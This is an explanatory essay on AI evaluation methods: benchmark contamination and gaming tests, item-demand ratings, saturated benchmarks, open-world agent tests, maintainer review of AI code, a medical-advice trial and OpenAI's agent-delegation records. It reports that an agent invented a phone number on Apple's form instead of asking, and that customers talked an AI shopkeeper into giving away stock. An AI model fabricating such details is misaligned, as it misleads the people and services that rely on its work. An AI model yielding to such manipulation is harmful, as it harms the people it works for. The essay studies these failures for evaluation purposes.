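The suspicious score also affects the prediction. Some models in the data have results on only four benchmarks, so one inflated score can noticeably raise a model's estimated capability and make the gap between its actual and predicted scores look smaller. It is safer to estimate the model's capability without the suspicious score, then predict the score from that estimate.

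### What could explain the extra points

A model may score higher than predicted on a benchmark simply because it is better at the skill the benchmark tests. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They consider this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on programming and Google DeepMind more on images.

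If only one of a model's programming scores is unusually high, contamination or familiarity with that benchmark's format becomes a more likely explanation. Testing the model on newly written items, as in GSM1k, would help check this.

The testing setup is another possible cause. Many of the scores came from outside organizations that tested different models with different software. When a model had results from several setups, Ho and colleagues used the highest, which favors models that people tested more often. They did exclude systems built specifically for SWE-bench Verified.

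### A test for benchmark gaming

Ho and colleagues also used the scale to test whether models do better on the benchmarks that developers report. They classified a benchmark as "optimized for" if any of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had ever publicly reported a score on it. SWE-bench Verified met this definition, but SimpleBench and GeoBench did not.

The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers kept only benchmarks created in 2024 or later. This left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that had results for the most models. They used each group to make a separate estimate of each model's capability. To put both estimates on the same scale, they added one benchmark to both groups as a common reference, then repeated the calculation with other reference benchmarks.

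On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. At 0.55 units a year, that is just over a fifth of a year's progress, or between two and three months, though Ho and colleagues call it a sixth of a year.

Any division of the benchmarks into two groups would probably produce some difference, so the researchers used a permutation test to see how large a difference could arise by chance. For each reference benchmark, they divided the others at random 100 times and measured the difference each time. The p-value is the share of random divisions that produced a difference at least as large as the real one. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so there was no statistically significant sign of gaming.

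This does not show that gaming was negligible. If the test counts differences in both directions, a p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of about 0.1 units, so the data would be compatible with an advantage of up to about 0.3 units, more than half a year's progress. The classification is also crude, because a developer can prepare for a benchmark without reporting it or report one without special preparation. Google DeepMind funded the research and employs two of its five authors, but the code is public, so others can repeat the analysis.

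The test would also miss preparation that helps on every benchmark. Suppose that practice with common test formats adds *g* to a model's effective capability everywhere. Its expected score becomes

σ(slope × (capability + *g* − difficulty))

The equation can't separate *g* from capability. Scores on both groups of benchmarks would rise by the same amount, so the difference between them would remain zero. One way to reveal such an effect is to give every model equal preparation, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did.

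The scale could also hide a boost that all models received only on the reported benchmarks. Adding *g* to every model's capability on a benchmark has the same effect as subtracting *g* from the benchmark's difficulty, so the calculation could attribute the boost to easier benchmarks. The common reference doesn't prevent this, because its scores are identical in both groups. The scale is better for finding a developer whose models gain an unusual amount on reported benchmarks than for measuring a boost that every developer's models share.

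### Predicting one mathematics score from another

In *Prescriptive Scaling*, Zhang and colleagues based their check for contamination on the 2025 AIME on its release date. They assumed that only models released after February 6, 2025 could have trained on its problems. MATH-500 was older than all the models they compared, so any of them could have trained on it. They fitted the equation

logit(AIME score) = *α* + *β* · logit(MATH-500 score) + *γL*

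where logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the inverse of the sigmoid, and *L* is 1 for models released after that date and 0 for earlier ones. If later models did better on the AIME than their MATH-500 scores would predict, *γ* would be positive. A *γ* of 0.4, for example, would raise an expected score of 50% to about 60%.

Among 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, *γ* was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out modest contamination.

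Even a clearly positive *γ* would have more than one explanation. Many reasoning models came out after the cutoff, and they may have improved more on difficult competition problems than on the easier ones in MATH-500. Contamination of MATH-500, which Wu and colleagues found in Qwen models, could also bias *γ* in either direction. If later models were more contaminated with MATH-500, their AIME scores would look low relative to their MATH-500 scores, which could hide contamination of AIME.

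### Rating what each item demands

We can't tell from a single capability number which skill improved. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) present ADeLe, a method that rates each item's demands on 18 scales. Most of the scales cover abilities, such as logical reasoning, or kinds of knowledge. Each scale runs from 0, meaning the item makes no demand of that kind, to 5 or above. In one classic story, Anne moves Sally's marble without Sally seeing, so Sally looks for it where she left it. A question about where Sally will look may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

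GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of items, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. The ratings also show what the benchmarks require. For example, one set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made substantial demands on most of the other scales.

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale using only the items that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They estimate the level of demand at which the model would succeed half the time. For knowledge of natural science, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 and answered 62% of the selected items correctly. If the test had included the hardest of these items 500 times each, the model's overall average would have fallen below 40%, but its estimated ability would still be 4.3 because its average at each level would not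 change.

One scale, called atypicality, rates how unlikely an item is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks and tests. It could help detect memorization, because a model that does much better on familiar items than on unusual ones with the same other demands may have memorized the answers. But GPT-4o has no access to another model's training data, so it can rate only how familiar an item looks. Atypicality also tends to rise with the other demands, which makes its effect hard to isolate.

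### Predicting success on new tasks

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues then trained a separate predictor of which items the model would solve, based on the ratings and on how hard each answer is to guess. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen item the model solved had received a higher predicted chance of success than one it failed. Random predictions would score 0.5 and perfect ones 1. The table compares these predictors with a small Llama model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. The averages give more weight to stronger models.

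| Items to predict | Ratings, average | Ratings, GPT-4o | Ratings, o1 | Fine-tuned Llama, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The ratings were most useful on new benchmarks, where the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell further. They worked less well for reasoning models such as o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of items hard enough to challenge these models. The shortage is probably a greater problem for current models.

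Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version published in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will succeed. The figure is close to both models' AUROC on familiar tasks, so it may be AUROC rather than the share of correct predictions. If it is the share of correct predictions, the baseline for GPT-4o is 71%, the accuracy of always predicting success.

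An evaluator could use the same method to check a suspicious score by training a predictor on the new model's results on other benchmarks, then adding up its predicted chances of success on the items in the suspicious one. A general gain should raise both the predicted total and the actual score. On new benchmarks, the predicted chances differed from actual success rates by about 4 points on average, although the error on any one benchmark could be larger. Zhou and colleagues did not test the method on models deliberately trained on test items.

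### One number or a profile

There is good evidence that much of AI progress is general. In *Prescriptive Scaling*, Zhang and colleagues found that three shared components accounted for about 95% of the variation between models across six benchmarks. Only the first rose clearly with the computing power used in pre-training.

But a single number doesn't show important differences between skills. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the score that only the top 2% of models with 13 billion parameters would exceed. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, this score rose from 3% to 94% on difficult mathematics problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge. The ADeLe results were similar: knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while reasoning models had an advantage in logic, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds. The result for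 understanding other minds is less certain because it is based on only about 300 items.

Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham, who analyzed nearly the same data and needed two components to explain most of the variation. The first was general capability. He called the second "Claudiness", a combination of strong programming and weaker vision and mathematics that is common in Claude models. On the capability scale, this pattern appears only as unexplained high and low scores.

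A profile can explain such scores, but it can also make contamination look like ability. If a developer trains a model on thousands of logic puzzles in one benchmark's format, the model's estimated logical ability may rise even if it gets no better at other kinds of logic problems. Comparing its results on several logic benchmarks would reveal this, but their average might not. A profile doesn't need many scales, since Zhou and colleagues found that six of theirs predicted success about as well as the full set.

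The two methods also need different data. Anyone can calculate a capability scale from published averages, but the estimates depend on which models and benchmarks the calculation includes. For example, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without changing any model's answers. ADeLe estimates a model's abilities from that model's results alone, so adding other models doesn't change the estimates, but it needs the model's answer to every item.

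### When every model gets the answers right

All of these methods become less precise when a benchmark is saturated (the best models solve nearly all of it). On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model two units above scores 98%. That 10-point gap represents almost two years of progress at the average rate, and errors in the test could hide much of the gap.

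*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether models' written solutions reveal differences in ability when every answer is correct. The researchers grouped models by half-year of release. For each period, they counted an item as saturated if the three strongest models from the previous period had all solved it. They used item response theory to measure the new models' abilities on the remaining, harder items. They then tried to predict these abilities using only correct solutions to the saturated items.

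In the most accurate method, a language model read two correct solutions and judged which came from the more capable model. It compared each pair in both orders, in case it favored the one it read first. Comparisons between older models of known ability showed how to convert these judgments into estimates.

For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26, so predictions were typically off by about half a unit on this study's scale. The baseline, which assigned every new model the average ability of the previous period's models, had an error of 1.37. Measuring the length and style of solutions, or having a model score each one separately, did not significantly improve on the baseline.

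The baseline was easy to beat because it assumed no progress. The study's overall estimates show that the average model's programming ability rose by about one unit between late 2025 and early 2026. The early-2026 models were also so similar in ability that predicting their true average for every model would have left an error of only about 0.11. A fairer baseline would add the progress usually made in half a year, so that beating it would require distinguishing between the new models.

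Comparing solutions improved significantly on the baseline in programming and cybersecurity, but not in science or mathematics when the researchers analyzed them separately. Hiding the models' reasoning more than tripled the error in programming, from 0.18 to 0.62. This is a practical problem because developers of commercial models usually keep the reasoning private. Even with the reasoning hidden, the method beat the baseline for all six commercial models tested on programming.

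The method failed badly when the first reasoning models in the data appeared in early 2025. In mathematics, it underestimated the abilities of five of them by 2.1 to 3.0 units, because the comparisons between older models no longer showed how a solution related to ability. Removing the reasoning text reduced the squared error by only about half.

A targeted fix could cause a similar problem if it involves training a model on a stronger model's solutions. The model might then write convincing solutions to familiar problems without being able to solve harder ones. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on such solutions and another on ordinary material, then checking whether the method overestimates the first copy's ability on new problems.

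## Extended work in realistic settings

Most of the benchmarks behind these statistics use tasks with a clear goal and an answer that a program can check, but longer work often has neither. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to test AI agents on such work, and many of the problems the agents ran into would be hard to reproduce in a short test. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, people talked it into giving away stock. A team of Claude agents wrote a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run) that passed 99% of a standard set of tests. But once the compiler reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else. It also produced less efficient code than an established compiler with optimizations turned off.

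In real work, the goal may be unclear, circumstances may change partway through, and other people have their own interests. Some standards are unwritten, and an early decision can make every later step harder. Short tests leave out most of these difficulties. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues noted that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. This matters more as tasks get longer and small errors add up.

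A developer can't easily prepare a model for all of this at once, so progress on long, realistic tasks is good evidence of general improvement. However, that progress is hard to measure.

### An agent publishes an app

Kapoor and colleagues use the term open-world evaluation for a test made up of one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and the researchers study the record of what the agent did instead of relying on an average score.

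For their own first test, the researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent combined Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, software that lets a model run commands and use a browser over many days. They were less interested in the programming than in the rest of the job, such as obtaining security certificates, publishing a privacy policy and completing Apple's forms. The agent took about 45 minutes to write and submit a breathing-exercise app, and Apple approved it ten days later.

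People had to step in five times. Four interventions resulted from Apple's security rules, the researchers' requirement that they approve the release, or a crash in OpenClaw. The fifth resulted from the agent's own failure to find login details it had received earlier. An automatic benchmark might have failed the agent at the first obstacle, even though the agent could do the rest of the work.

Recording only a pass would also have hidden some flaws. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has visible formatting errors. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking, much like the silent guesses in tests with missing information. The researchers had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. Apple approved the app despite these flaws, so the approval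 is weak evidence of its quality.

The record also showed that the agent became more efficient without being told to. The test cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went to developing and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. During the wait, the agent handed these checks to subagents and started keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

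### What a single success is worth

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can both overestimate and underestimate what agents can do. A task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on, so scores can rise without much benefit to users. For example, a model that always guesses will do better on multiple-choice medical questions, but guessing is harmful when a doctor relies on the answer. Benchmarks can also underestimate agents that fail because of a small budget, a usage limit or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors). Researchers who test an agent on only one task can afford a large budget and help the agent past such obstacles.

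With this approach, one success is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could still publish its app in a single test. Ten successes in ten attempts would be much stronger evidence, but at $1,000 per attempt they would cost $10,000. Kapoor and colleagues think a better setup could cut the price by a factor of ten. They recommend reporting the success rate for a given budget alongside the best result wherever possible.

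The test is also hard to repeat fairly with a newer model. Apple may change its forms, and a later agent can search the web for accounts of how an earlier one succeeded. Kapoor and colleagues published their agent's full records, which lets outsiders check their conclusions but also gives developers material to train on. Their test is good evidence that an agent could publish a simple app with little help. It doesn't measure improvement, because they didn't give an older model the same task.

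Human help also makes the result harder to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the crash on OpenClaw rather than the agent was a judgment call. If evaluators don't record each intervention and the reason for it, readers can't tell how much of the work the agent did.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

Expert judgment can also show what an automatic score misses across many tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this with SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems that OpenAI no longer reports scores on. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) recruited four project maintainers, who decide which code changes to accept. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their own projects, which account for 95 of the 500 problems. An earlier METR comparison covered only 18 tasks and used METR's own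 staff as reviewers.

The changes came from five models released in 2024 or 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change, and included 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection doesn't always mean a change is bad.

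METR's counts imply that the models passed the automatic tests on about 56% of the problems, but maintainers would have accepted their solutions to only about 21%. To allow for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided the acceptance rates by 0.68. The adjusted acceptance rate was still an average of 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7.

This adjustment assumes that maintainers never accept bad work. Let *g* be the share of changes that are good enough, *r* the share of good changes that maintainers reject, and *s* the share of bad changes that they accept. The share they accept overall is

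*g*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *g*)*s*

If 50% of the changes are good (*g*), and maintainers reject 32% of the good ones (*r*) and accept none of the bad ones (*s*), they accept 34% of all changes. Dividing by 0.68 then gives the correct figure of 50%. But if they also accept 10% of the bad changes, they accept 39% overall, and the adjusted figure is 57%. Accepting bad changes would make the models look better than they are, so the true gap would be larger than METR's estimate.

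METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the automatic tests, which could make the gap look too large. When maintainers reviewed 31 of these changes, covering 27 problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. With so few problems reviewed, the true share of such problems could be as high as about 19%. The unfair tests that OpenAI's audit found are a reason to take the higher figures seriously.

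Maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code. They rejected others that worked but were too long or didn't follow the project's conventions. These reasons also show how the models improved. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly rose, but many solutions went from failing the automatic tests to falling short only in code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

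METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. But METR also made the task easier by telling maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a change include its own tests.

It is less clear whether real usefulness improved more slowly than the benchmark score. METR estimates that the acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The blog Entropic Thoughts found that a constant acceptance rate fit the later part of METR's data better than a rising one, and concluded that language models had not become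 better at programming for over a year. The data include too few models to support this conclusion. The acceptance rate could also stay flat while models progressed from writing code that fails the tests to writing code that works but needs tidying. As the blog notes, METR had not measured newer models.

Expert review doesn't rule out contamination, because a model that reproduced the original human fix from memory would probably satisfy the maintainers about as often as the human programmers did.

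### Medical advice in conversation

The maintainers judged finished work, but many people use AI through conversation, where a good answer also depends on what the user says and understands. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomized trial of 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read descriptions of medical situations and had to say what the condition might be and what to do about it, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they would normally turn to, such as a search engine.

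When the models received the full descriptions without a user, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group did better at naming conditions, at about 47%, and chose the right action about as often.

Information was lost both before and after the models made useful suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of conversations. Users often left out symptoms at first. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Even when a model suggested a relevant condition, users often didn't include it in their final answer. The models usually offered several possibilities, and users had no good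 way to choose between them.

The models were also inconsistent. Two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, which is an emergency. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers assigned people at random, so differences in who chose to use AI can't explain the result. But the participants were not ill. Someone with a real headache can describe it without remembering a written case, and has a stronger reason to ask follow-up questions. The control group could also use familiar health websites, so the trial compares AI with other sources of advice rather than with no help.

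All three models date from 2024, and a current model may ask better questions or give clearer advice, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how people would do today. The trial still shows why a higher score on a medical exam isn't enough to establish that a model will help users more. These models already recognized nearly all the conditions on their own, so more medical knowledge would have helped users very little.

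The researchers also replaced the human participants with language models that played the patient. The simulated patients did much better than the real people, and their results did not predict where people would struggle. This is a reason for caution about other tests with simulated users, including those in which a model reveals its instructions piece by piece.

### Records of AI research

AI developers can also draw evidence from their own researchers' work, since these researchers now give agents long tasks every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the agents finish this work without human help. The table groups the results by how long each task would take a person, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

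| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of task. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

These records cover work that researchers needed done, with its unclear instructions and unfamiliar errors. Nobody wrote the tasks for a test, so there was no answer key to leak. The records also cover far more tasks than an open-world evaluation could. However, OpenAI could have trained its agents on earlier sessions by the same researchers, so part of the gain might be limited to OpenAI's own tools and code. Checking whether it is would require a test at another organization.

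The main problem is that researchers choose what to delegate. As they learn what agents do well, they may hand over more of those tasks, and the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. The next table illustrates this with invented figures for two types of task.

| Type of task | Share of tasks, March | Success, March | Share of tasks, October | Success, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
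| Monitoring | 30% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Serving code | 70% | 12% | 40% | 25% |
| All tasks | 100% | 23.4% | 100% | 46.0% |

To find out how much the agents improved, we can apply October's success rates to March's mix of tasks:

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 25% = 35.5%

In this example, about 12 of the 23 points come from better agents and the other 11 from the change in what researchers delegated. OpenAI could publish the same calculation for its real data. It acknowledges that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure ability alone.

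An earlier OpenAI post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), reports that researchers increasingly delegated longer and higher-level work. If the tasks within each time band also became harder, the success rate would understate how much the agents improved.

The success rates in that post also depend heavily on how success is defined. A classifier, itself an AI agent, judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents succeed at 46% of the tasks with a known outcome, but the outcome of 30% of all tasks is unknown, the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The September figures also counted tasks in which a person had stepped in, which happened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures count only work that agents finished unaided, and OpenAI had also updated its method,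 so we can't compare the two posts directly.

Researchers were also giving their agents more resources. The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. Some of the gain may therefore come from more computing time or better software around the model.

Success on delegated tasks isn't the same as progress in research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's researchers still criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". The researchers credited people with the ideas they sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early results on the InnovationEval test that AI cannot yet automate AI research.

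According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so a change in how Claude rates work could look like a change in how much work it leads.

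### Controlling who does what

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Since everyone did the same task, the difference can't come from better choices about what to delegate. But this was a pilot with only one task, and a program's running time is unusually easy to measure.

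Random assignment can't prevent selection bias if participants decide which work to include. METR found that AI slowed down experienced open-source developers in early 2025. In a follow-up with newer models, some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study. METR concluded in its February 2026 progress report that the true speedup was probably larger than measured, and that this selection made the method unreliable. Finding people willing to work without AI may become harder as AI becomes more useful.

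### How to score judgment over many tasks

Expert grading can combine the realism of long tasks with the larger samples of a benchmark, but it is slow and expensive, and experts disagree. The need for it is growing nonetheless. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

At least two experts should grade each piece of work independently. METR gave each code change to only one maintainer, so it couldn't measure how often two would have agreed. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

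κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

Here *p*_o is how often the graders agree, and *p*_e is how often they would agree by chance. If two graders each accept 68% of the work at random, they will agree about 56% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is about 0.54, just over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The 80% figure alone would overstate their consistency.

Low agreement can hide real progress. If graders wrongly reject a share *r* of good work and wrongly accept a share *s* of bad work, then a true gain in quality appears as

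observed gain = true gain × (1 − *r* − *s*)

With *r* at 32% and *s* at 10%, a true gain of 20 points would be measured as less than 12 points. A majority vote reduces this error. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A vote doesn't help with mistakes that all the graders share, such as a preference for confident writing.

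The graders also shouldn't know which model did the work, or whether a person did it. To measure improvement, evaluators can ask graders to compare an old and a new model's work on the same task, shown in random order, so that a strict grader is equally strict with both. But the new model can win every comparison and still produce work that nobody would use, so graders should also say whether each piece is good enough. Keeping the comparison fully blind is difficult. METR removed leftover debugging files that would have counted against the AI-written code, but acknowledges that maintainers may have recognized some of the human changes.

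Language models sometimes replace expert graders. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of GDPval, a test of professional work that OpenAI designed for expert graders. Its results usually come from a version graded by a language model. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested an automated reviewer on AI-written research papers and concluded that it "cannot be trusted in isolation". An automated grader is more useful if evaluators regularly compare its grades with those of experts, separately for each type of task.

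Experts also need enough time to check the work. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI. A grader who spends ten minutes on a long proof or a large program can easily miss such a mistake.

Evaluators should report results by type of task, since an average of 79% and 25% would not describe either kind of work at OpenAI. Each type also needs enough tasks, because a 25% success rate on 50 tasks has a margin of error of about 12 points.

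Graders' standards can also change over time. METR points out that open-source projects may change their expectations as agents write and review more of their code. Evaluators can check for this by mixing some unlabeled work from an earlier round into each new one. If the graders score that work lower than before, their standards have risen, and the new model's scores need a matching correction.
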